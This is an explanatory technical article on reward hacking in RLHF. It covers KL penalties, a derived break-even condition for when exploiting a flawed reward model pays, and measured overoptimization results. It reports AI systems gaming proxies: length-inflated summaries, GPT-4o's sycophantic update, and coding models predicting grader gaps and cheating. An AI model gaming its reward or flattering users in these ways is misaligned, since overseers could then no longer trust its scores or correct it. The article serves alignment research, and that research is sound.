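# When known flaws in an objective are too costly to exploit, and when that stops holding

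## Background: proxy rewards, RLHF and arbitrage

A proxy reward is the score that people train or select an AI system on when they cannot directly measure what they want, which is called the true reward. The two rarely match, and an exploit is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Developers often know that a proxy is flawed and train on it anyway, and sometimes little goes wrong because the flaw is not worth exploiting. Economists know a similar pattern from financial markets, where traders can see that a price is wrong and still not trade on it.

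An early experiment at OpenAI shows the pattern in AI training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, and scored each summary with a second network that predicted which summaries people prefer. They knew that this network was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger scoring network scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. They also knew that a model optimized very hard against an earlier version of the scoring network wrote long, misspelled summaries full of question marks and pleas for help. Yet people preferred the main models' summaries to the human-written ones, about 65% of the time for the larger model even after a correction for length. The flaw still had a small effect,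 since the summaries grew longer, and length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over one that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

### How RLHF works

The summarizers were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model that RLHF optimizes is called the policy. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to each answer the model might give to a prompt. The base policy is the model before optimization.

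Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a three-step RLHF process to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The result was the base policy.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. On these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
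3. The policy answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model is trained so that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log odds that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one. A lead of one unit therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. The fit is rough. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group about 70% of the time. So the policy learns from an approximation of the judgments of a few dozen people, who often disagreed.

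Human comparisons are only one source of proxy rewards. Some developers replace the labelers with an AI judge, and many use a verifiable reward for mathematics and code, computed by a program such as a set of unit tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that all of these reduce a complicated goal to a simple score, so very different behaviours can get the same score. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to both a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

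### The KL penalty

RLHF as described so far would let the policy drift anywhere the reward model's errors led it. Both OpenAI teams therefore subtracted a penalty from the score. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy's total reward was

reward model score(x, y) − β · ln[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the base policy. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the two policies. It measures how far the policy has moved, in units called nats. The coefficient β sets the charge per nat.

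Suppose that a model can give only two answers to some prompt, an honest one and an exploit. The base policy gives the exploit 1% of the time, and training raises that to 50%. The KL divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34 ≈ 1.61 nats.

At β = 0.05, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, the penalty is about 0.08 reward units. Suppose instead that the base policy already gives the exploit half the time and training raises that to 99%. The exploit's probability again rises by 49 percentage points, but the divergence is only 0.64 nats. The penalty is largest for behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. Whether it deters the exploit depends on how it compares with the extra score the exploit earns.

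Because it is impossible to sum over every text a language model might write, practitioners sample answers from the current policy and average the difference between the two models' log probabilities, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer and keeps it near the kind of text the reward model saw in training, where its scores are meaningful.

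Most RLHF implementations still include the penalty, but it is no longer universal. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularization, Lambert describes a shift to small fixed values of β in RLHF, and to no penalty in many recipes for reasoning models and agents, including GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero.

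### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a pattern found in statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart's own wording is more useful here because it mentions pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link between proxy and goal can fail:

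- **Regressional:** selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds.
- **Causal:** acting on the measure breaks its connection to the goal.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims games the measure.

They add that the importance of all these effects depends on how strongly the proxy is optimized. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they varied β. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, quality fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. This pattern, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, is called overoptimization.

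Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave reward hacking its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward that policy π earns, and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the two rewards are hackable. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable because they don't rank any two cleaning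 plans in opposite orders.

Such safe cases are fragile. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can assign any probabilities to their actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, so practically every useful proxy is hackable.

The definition of hackability only establishes that an exploit exists. It doesn't account for how hard it is to move from the better policy to the worse one, or how likely training is to find the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and propose that later work weight each bad policy by the chance of encountering it during optimization. They advise restricting the available policies or limiting the optimization, both of which make an exploit harder or impossible to reach.

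Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it counts such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the base policy. This excludes many harmless disagreements in ranking. But the definition assumes that the optimizer reaches the proxy's maximum, which the cost of exploiting a flaw might prevent.

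### Arbitrage and friction

Finance researchers have studied costly exploits for longer than AI researchers have. Arbitrage means buying something at a low price in one market while selling the same thing at a higher price in another. In textbooks it needs no capital and carries no risk, so traders should close any price gap at once. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, show how this can fail even in a simple case. Two identical futures contracts for German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down deposits of 6,500 marks. If both prices settle at 242,500, the trader collects 2,500 marks from each exchange. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader owes another 5,000 marks, even though the opportunity has improved. A trader who cannot raise the money must close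 the position at a loss. Most arbitrageurs also manage other people's money, and investors who see only the loss may withdraw their funds at the worst moment.

Friction is anything that makes an exploit difficult, risky or expensive to find or use. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) lists several frictions in arbitrage: risk, the cost of short selling (borrowing a security to sell it), and limits on borrowing and on traders' own capital. With enough friction, even an obvious mispricing can persist. In 2000, for example, 3Com's shares traded for less than its stake in Palm was worth. In AI training, the main frictions are the KL penalty, the computation needed to find an exploit, and the risk of detection.

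### The margin and three kinds of cost

The margin is the cost of an exploit minus its reward gain, Δ, which is how much more reward the exploit earns than the best available alternative. An exploit that earns full marks has no reward gain if honest work also earns full marks. While the margin is positive, the flaw goes mostly unexploited.

Costs differ in when they fall due:

- **Per-use cost:** the exploiter pays every time, as with a trading fee or a KL penalty.
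- **Discovery cost:** the exploiter pays once, to find the exploit.
- **Detection cost:** the exploiter pays only if caught, as with a fine.

For a trader, all of these are sums of money and simply add up. If c is the cost of each use, F the cost of finding the exploit, N the number of uses, q the chance of getting caught on any one use and L the resulting loss, then

margin per use = c + F/N + qL − Δ.

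Suppose an exploit gains 3 and costs 1 per use, took 1,000 to find, and carries a 1% chance of losing 50 with each use. Over N uses, the margin (average cost minus gain per use) is 1,000/N − 1.5, so the exploit yields a net gain after about 667 uses. More uses reduce the discovery cost per use but leave the per-use and detection costs unchanged. The risk of a forced sale in the bond trade is counted like a detection cost, as a loss multiplied by its probability.

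The formula does not apply literally to a model in training, because the model has no money to spend. The KL penalty is a term that the designer wrote into the training objective and can remove by setting β to zero. If an exploit's extra score is smaller than the extra penalty, training makes the exploit less likely. The discovery cost does not appear in the objective, but it limits search. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the policy actually produces, so an exploit that never appears in the samples earns no reward, however high it would have scored. The developer pays for the computation. Detection affects training only if the designer acts on it, for instance by cutting the reward for answers that a monitor flags.

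### Who has to know

A flaw counts as known and tolerated only if the designer knows of it, but the optimizer may not have found it yet. If training has never produced the exploit, the discovery cost alone protects the proxy, and that protection can vanish as soon as one sample contains the exploit. If the policy can already produce the exploit, only the per-use and detection costs still protect the proxy.

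Problems also arise when the optimizer exploits something the designer is not measuring. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew three days after release because the model flattered users and validated nearly anything they told it. During training, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards. The new version did well on benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

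A language model may know of an exploit because it has stumbled on one, but it may also be able to predict what its grader will accept. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) treats this ability as separate from cheating. In its coding experiments, AI judges read a model's reasoning and scored it separately for predicting the grader's verdict and for spotting a usable gap between the grader and the real task. The researchers also probed models directly for this knowledge. Only models that showed measurable knowledge on these probes visibly cheated, but knowledge did not always lead to cheating. Training models to follow instructions and please human raters seemed to strengthen the knowledge, while their safety behaviour partly kept them from acting on it.

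## When an exploit pays: the break-even condition

Whether an exploit is worth using under a KL penalty depends on its reward gain Δ, its base probability p and the penalty coefficient β. The exact condition follows from a standard result about the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and write r(y) for the proxy reward of answer y and π₀(y) for its probability under the base policy. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

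J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

With β at zero, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. If that answer is an exploit, it takes over completely, however rare it was to begin with. With β above zero, the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

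where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer starts from its base probability and gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, includes a compact version. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Substitute this for r(y) in the objective, and the terms in π₀ cancel:

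J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian inference, where the base policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how much weight the evidence gets. An exploit is then like an improbable hypothesis, which can still become probable if the evidence for it is strong enough.

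### The break-even gain

Now sort the possible answers into two groups, the exploit and everything else. The exploit group includes every wording that carries it out, and p is their combined base probability. Suppose that everything else scores r and the exploit scores r + Δ. Tilting multiplies the first group's probability by exp(r/β) and the exploit's by exp((r + Δ)/β). In the ratio of the two, both r and Z cancel. If s is the exploit's share of the best policy's output, then

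ln[ s/(1−s) ] = ln[ p/(1−p) ] + Δ/β

The left side is the exploit's log-odds after training, and the first term on the right is its log-odds before training. The reward adds Δ/β. The exploit takes half the output when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

Δ = β ln[ (1−p)/p ]

For a rare exploit this is roughly β ln(1/p). The margin is therefore

m = β ln[ (1−p)/p ] − Δ

and the exploit's share is

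s = 1 / (1 + exp(m/β)).

Rarity gives limited protection because the break-even gain grows only logarithmically with it. Making an exploit ten times rarer raises that gain by just 2.3β.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition for pairs of individual outputs. The paper is about why reinforcement learning makes models repetitive, but the arithmetic is the same whether or not the higher-scoring output is a good one. In a toy problem, one group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the base policy, and a rarer group had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula puts the switch at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. After optimization, the first group was more probable at β = 0.15 and the rarer group was more probable at β = 0.10.

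In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the ratio directly to reward hacking. They trained image generators with a reward for text that software could read, such as the words on a shop sign. With ordinary training, the text stayed legible but the pictures became noisy and their backgrounds blurred. If the proxy scores the worse of two images higher and the base policy gives them equal probability, the optimal policy favours the worse image. It favours the better image only if the base policy makes that image more likely by enough to outweigh the proxy's error.

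The condition helps explain why Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers grew somewhat wordy but did not end up producing pleas for help. If a fifth of the base policy's summaries were overlong, then at their β of 0.05 a gain of only 0.07 would make overlong summaries half the output. An exploit with a base probability of one in a million would need a gain of 0.69 to do the same. On a reward model's scale, a lead of 0.69 means odds of about 2 to 1 that a labeler prefers the answer, so a fairly ordinary error in the reward model would be enough.

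### How steep the switch is

The table gives the exploit's share for a reward gain of 1.

| Base probability p | β | Break-even gain | Margin at Δ = 1 | Exploit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 2.76 | +1.76 | 0.015% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1.38 | +0.38 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.92 | −0.08 | 69% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the one-in-a-million exploit from a small share of the policy's output to nearly all of it. Most of that change happens between β = 0.086, where the share is 10%, and β = 0.062, where it is 90%. A developer who tunes β in small steps could cross that whole range in a single step. Making the exploit a hundred times more common under the base policy, with β still at 0.1, also raises its share above half.

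A positive margin makes an exploit rare, not absent. In the second row the margin is positive, yet the exploit has gone from one answer in a million to about one in 46. The reason is that the penalty does not charge the same for every use. At a share s, the cost of a small further increase, per unit of share, is

β ( ln[ s/(1−s) ] − ln[ p/(1−p) ] )

This quantity is zero when s equals p, because the policy has not yet moved. It grows with s and reaches the break-even gain when s is one half. The best policy uses the exploit up to the point where this quantity equals Δ, so any exploit with a positive gain becomes at least slightly more common. Keeping the one-in-a-million exploit below one answer in a thousand would require a β of about 0.145, twice the value at which the exploit makes up half the output.

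The penalty also never pushes an exploit's probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy keeps every action the base policy could take, and treats this as an advantage because it preserves variety. For a designer worried about exploits, the drawback is that any exploit the base policy could produce remains possible. A policy that exploits only occasionally is also hard to tell from the base policy by reading its output, as the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes. If 2.2% of answers contain an exploit, someone who reads 50 answers has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none.

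Much lower values of β are also used, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common. At that value, the break-even gain for an exploit with a base probability of one in a million is 0.014, and an exploit that gains 1 is worthwhile unless its base probability is below about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Values of β can only be compared relative to the scale of the rewards. But if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a penalty this small deters almost nothing that the model is at all likely to write.

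### A real string that costs too much

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found a flaw whose exploit has a probability below 10⁻⁴³⁴ and worked out what exploiting it would require. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, with Llama 2 7B-chat as the base policy. Because random sampling seldom reaches extreme scores, they ran an automated search for token strings that Starling would score highly. The search method, taken from work on breaking chatbots' safeguards, starts from a string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score.

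The best string scored 2.2377, about 1.9 above the reported average for Llama's own answers. But its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7, which makes p about 10⁻⁵⁸². If the string used all 133 tokens that the search allowed, Llama gave each token, on average, a chance of roughly one in 24,000.

Kwa and colleagues considered a policy that behaves like Llama 99% of the time and outputs this string the other 1%. When a policy uses a very rare string a fraction α of the time, the KL divergence is approximately α ln(α/p). Here that is

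0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) ≈ 13.35 nats.

The average reward rises by only 0.01 × 1.905 ≈ 0.019. The string therefore improves the objective only if β is below 0.019/13.35, or about 0.0014. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be about 35 times the gain in reward.

Kwa and colleagues give the gain as 0.0257, which does not match their product, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329). It would be right if Llama's average were −0.3329, so a minus sign may be missing. With that correction, the threshold would be about 0.0019, which makes little difference.

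The break-even formula gives almost the same threshold, 1.905/1,339.7 ≈ 0.0014. The switch is abrupt for a string this improbable. If every other answer scored the average, the string's share would rise from 0.05% at β = 0.00143 to 85% at β = 0.00142.

The penalty would probably have to be even weaker than 0.0014 for the string to be the best choice, because the policy has better alternatives than the average answer. For the same 13.35 nats, it could restrict itself to the best one in about 630,000 of Llama's own answers, and Kwa and colleagues note that this kind of selection would gain far more reward.

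This is good evidence that a KL penalty can outweigh the reward from gibberish. It is weaker evidence about exploits in fluent prose, which a base policy is far more likely to write. A search for high scores alone ignores how probable a string is, so it does not favor these exploits. Kwa and colleagues also caution that they searched only a tiny part of the possible strings, so one with a higher reward could exist.

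### Where the formula errs

The formula describes the result of perfect optimization. It also assumes that the policy can find the exploit and that Δ and p stay fixed throughout. Each of these assumptions can fail, and some failures make exploitation more likely than the formula implies, while others make it less likely.

#### Training may not reach the optimum

The policy starts with the exploit at probability p and moves toward the share s. If training stops early, the exploit will usually be rarer than the formula predicts, and the gap can be very large for rare exploits. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses an idealized learner that maximizes expected reward, and shows that the push on each outcome equals its probability times its advantage over the current average. With two outcomes and no KL penalty, the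 exploit's log-odds rise at a rate of 2p(1−p)Δ. They rise 250,000 times more slowly when the exploit's probability is one in a million than when it is one half.

Rarity therefore affects how quickly training adopts an exploit much more than whether it eventually does. An exploit with a base probability of one in a million has a break-even gain only 1.5 times as high as one with a probability of one in 10,000, but its probability initially grows 100 times more slowly. Some of the protection that developers attribute to β may come from stopping training before the exploit becomes common. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance.

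Training can also overshoot. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimum would have kept the two answers in the base policy's ratio, yet all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the base policy already favoured. Sinha and colleagues' analysis suggests that whichever answer becomes more likely receives the larger updates, which make it more likely still. Predicted shares in the middle of the range, such as the 69% in the table, are therefore the least reliable. A real run might end near 100%, or near zero if honest answers became more likely first.

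#### The policy may not find the exploit

A run that draws 100,000 answers from the base policy has about a 10% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million exploit, and until it does, training cannot reinforce it. The formula therefore overstates the danger of rare exploits, sometimes greatly. Kwa and colleagues found their string by optimizing text directly against the reward model, but a policy sampling from Llama would almost never produce it.

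#### The reward gain may change

The derivation gave every honest answer the same score, but real scores vary, and high-scoring honest answers reduce the exploit's share of the output. Suppose the one-in-a-million exploit scores 1 above the average answer and β is 0.05. The formula gives the exploit 99.8% of the output. If one honest answer in 1,000 also scores 1 above average, tilting multiplies both by the same factor. Those honest answers stay 1,000 times more common than the exploit, and its share falls to about 0.1%. Measuring Δ from the average answer can greatly overstate the exploit's share, so the definition of Δ compares the exploit with the best available alternative, although a very rare alternative does little to reduce that share.

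The gain can also change during training. It shrinks as the policy gets better at the intended task, or if the designer cuts the reward for exploits that a monitor flags. It grows if the policy discovers stronger versions of the exploit. In the extreme case, Kwa and colleagues prove that if very large reward errors are not rare enough, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

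#### The base probability may change

A penalty that ties the policy to the base policy slows learning, so some developers periodically replace that reference with a recent copy of the policy being trained. GARDO (He and colleagues) uses this technique, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies it under the name "reference resets".

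After a reset, the exploit's current share becomes its new p. If each round of training reached its optimum, the log-odds would rise by Δ/β every round, so two rounds at β = 0.1 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.05. The exploit in the table would go from one in a million to 2.2% in the first round and to 99.8% in the second. A calculation that kept using the original p would still give 2.2% after the second round.

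Experimental results look better than that worst case. Ackermann et al. found that resets improved RLHF on a summarization task. They argue that resets steer training toward regions where small changes to the policy barely affect its score, and where the reward model tends to be more accurate. He et al. combine resets with a penalty on the roughly 10% of samples in each batch whose proxy scores differ most from those of two other reward models. Resets raise p for whatever the policy has already learned, so their effect depends on whether the policy has begun to learn an exploit by the time of the reset.

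#### The KL divergence may run the other way

KL divergence is not symmetric, and everything above uses the standard version, which averages over the trained policy's answers. The reverse comparison averages over the base policy's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some methods use it on purpose, and that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, may have ended up estimating it by accident. It leads to a different best policy,

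π*(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one.

This version penalizes the policy for abandoning what the base policy did, but barely penalizes it for adopting new behavior. The exploit makes up half the output when Δ = 2β(1 − 2p), which is about 2β for any rare exploit. This threshold no longer contains the logarithm of 1/p, so rarity provides almost no protection. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million exploit would make up about 90% of the output, compared with 2.2% under the standard penalty.

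## What a KL penalty achieves in measured RLHF runs

The break-even condition covers a single exploit with a known reward gain and base probability. A real reward model has many flaws, and nobody has a list of them. Researchers therefore measure their combined effect by optimizing a policy against a reward model and tracking the true reward as the policy moves away from the base policy.

### A reward model in place of people

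Having people judge answers throughout dozens of training runs would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a large reward model's score as the true reward. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons. These smaller models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, supplied the proxy reward.

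Most runs started from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had learned to imitate human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized it in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, with β at zero except in the runs that tested the penalty. The other was best-of-n, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n:

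KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Drawing 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats, and the largest experiment, with 60,000 answers, reached about 10.

One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 answers described a tornado, and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Individual prompts are erratic like this, but the averages over many prompts are smooth, with the proxy score rising steadily while the gold score rises and then falls.

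### The shape of the curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the base policy. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is how quickly the true reward improves at first, and b is how quickly overoptimization erodes that improvement. Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero, and the policy is no better than the base policy once R returns to zero.

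| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | d = a/(2b) | d = e^(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain used up | d = a/b | d = e^(a/b) |
| KL at that point | 4 times the peak KL | e² ≈ 7.4 times the peak KL |

With best-of-n, quadrupling the KL divergence can take far more samples. If the true reward peaked at n = 100, the gain would not run out until n reached about 5 million, where the divergence is four times as large. A reinforcement learning run can reach that divergence just by continuing to train.

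The RL peak is also very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. If a/b is 3, the peak is at about 55 nats. If b then falls by a tenth and a stays the same, the peak moves to about 106 nats and its height rises by about a quarter. Gao and colleagues saw this kind of improvement in their RL runs, where b fell smoothly as reward models got larger, while a single value of a fitted every size. Training on more comparisons also helped, but making four passes over the same ones did not, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

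The best-of-n curve has passed a stricter test than the RL curve. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the RL form because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives, but it can't be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

The decline rules out the simplest explanation of overoptimization, that the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but the true reward would still rise by a fixed fraction of the proxy's increase. Something else must cause the decline, such as noise with heavier tails or answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues think the second is mainly responsible.

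### The penalty acted like early stopping

To test the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several values of the penalty coefficient β. A higher β made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence. But at any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. A developer could have reached the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping sooner.

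The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as expected from an objective that rewards policies for gaining the most proxy reward per nat. In these runs, the additional proxy reward brought no measurable increase in true reward.

The break-even condition suggests why. The penalty is the same for an exploit and an equally rare good answer, so raising β deters both. A higher β helps only to the extent that exploits are rarer than the improvements the developer wants or earn less proxy reward.

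If the penalty mainly decides where training stops, the developer has to choose β fairly accurately. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. If the slope is c, a policy that maximizes c·d − β·d² ends at d = c/(2β), so halving β quadruples the KL divergence. If some value of β stops an RL run at its peak gold reward, a value 2.7 times lower lets the run continue until the whole gain in gold reward is lost. This is only a rough guide, because Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well. A developer without a gold model also cannot see where the peak is.

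Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

Comparing a run's checkpoints to a finished run is also a problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that a policy partway through training may have a lower proxy reward than another policy at the same KL divergence. They therefore trained a separate policy, roughly to convergence, for each value of β. This problem would matter for Gao and colleagues' conclusion if the additional optimization had improved the true reward in their runs, but it did not.

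Later results from Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty can do more than act as early stopping. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions, used GPT-4.1 nano both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results, and stopped every run early according to its win rate during training. From the smallest model to the largest, the models beat the reference answers 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2% of the time without a penalty, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% of the time with a tuned KL penalty. If the penalty only acted as early stopping, it should not have helped runs that already stopped early. The explicit penalty may have mattered more here because Ackermann and colleagues' simplified algorithm makes only one update per batch and lacks PPO's built-in restraint, though neither paper tests this.

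Early stopping has some theoretical support. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues trained policies in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, where they could compute the true and proxy rewards exactly. One of the two ways they varied optimisation pressure was a bonus for random behaviour, which amounts to a KL penalty toward a policy that picks every action with equal probability. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, so optimising an imperfect proxy often did not cause this decline.

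Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. The possible policies correspond to points in a many-sided solid, and each reward increases in a particular direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are broadly similar, optimizing the proxy improves both at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face, which may reduce the true reward. This is more likely when the angle between the two rewards is larger. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop.

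### A larger policy did not overoptimize more

Gao and colleagues compared their usual policy with one of 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although one might expect a more capable policy to exploit a reward model sooner. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, gave similar results.

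One hypothesis in the paper, based on Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation of RLHF, is that a larger model may be a better prior, meaning it imitates the human demonstrations more accurately, without putting more pressure on the reward model. The larger policy moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps.

Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are tiny compared with the leading models of 2026. Gao and colleagues also did not consider either policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that are. The result is therefore weak evidence that capability doesn't matter, but better evidence that the reward model's quality matters more than the policy's size among models that can't plan an exploit.

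### Ensembles reduce the gain from an exploit

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" and recommends correcting the reward instead. The penalty is subtracted from what the policy gains by exploiting an error, whereas a better reward reduces the gain itself.

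One way to correct the reward is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models: a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model of 7 billion, and proxies with up to 1.3 billion. To imitate disagreement among human labelers, they also ran versions in which a quarter of the comparisons had the wrong label. Each ensemble contained five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores in three ways:

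- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the five scores.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average score minus a multiple of the variance.

An exploit that inflates the score from one of the five reward models can still raise the mean, but it gains nothing under the worst-case rule. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization, but using the mean did lead to overoptimization when some labels were wrong.

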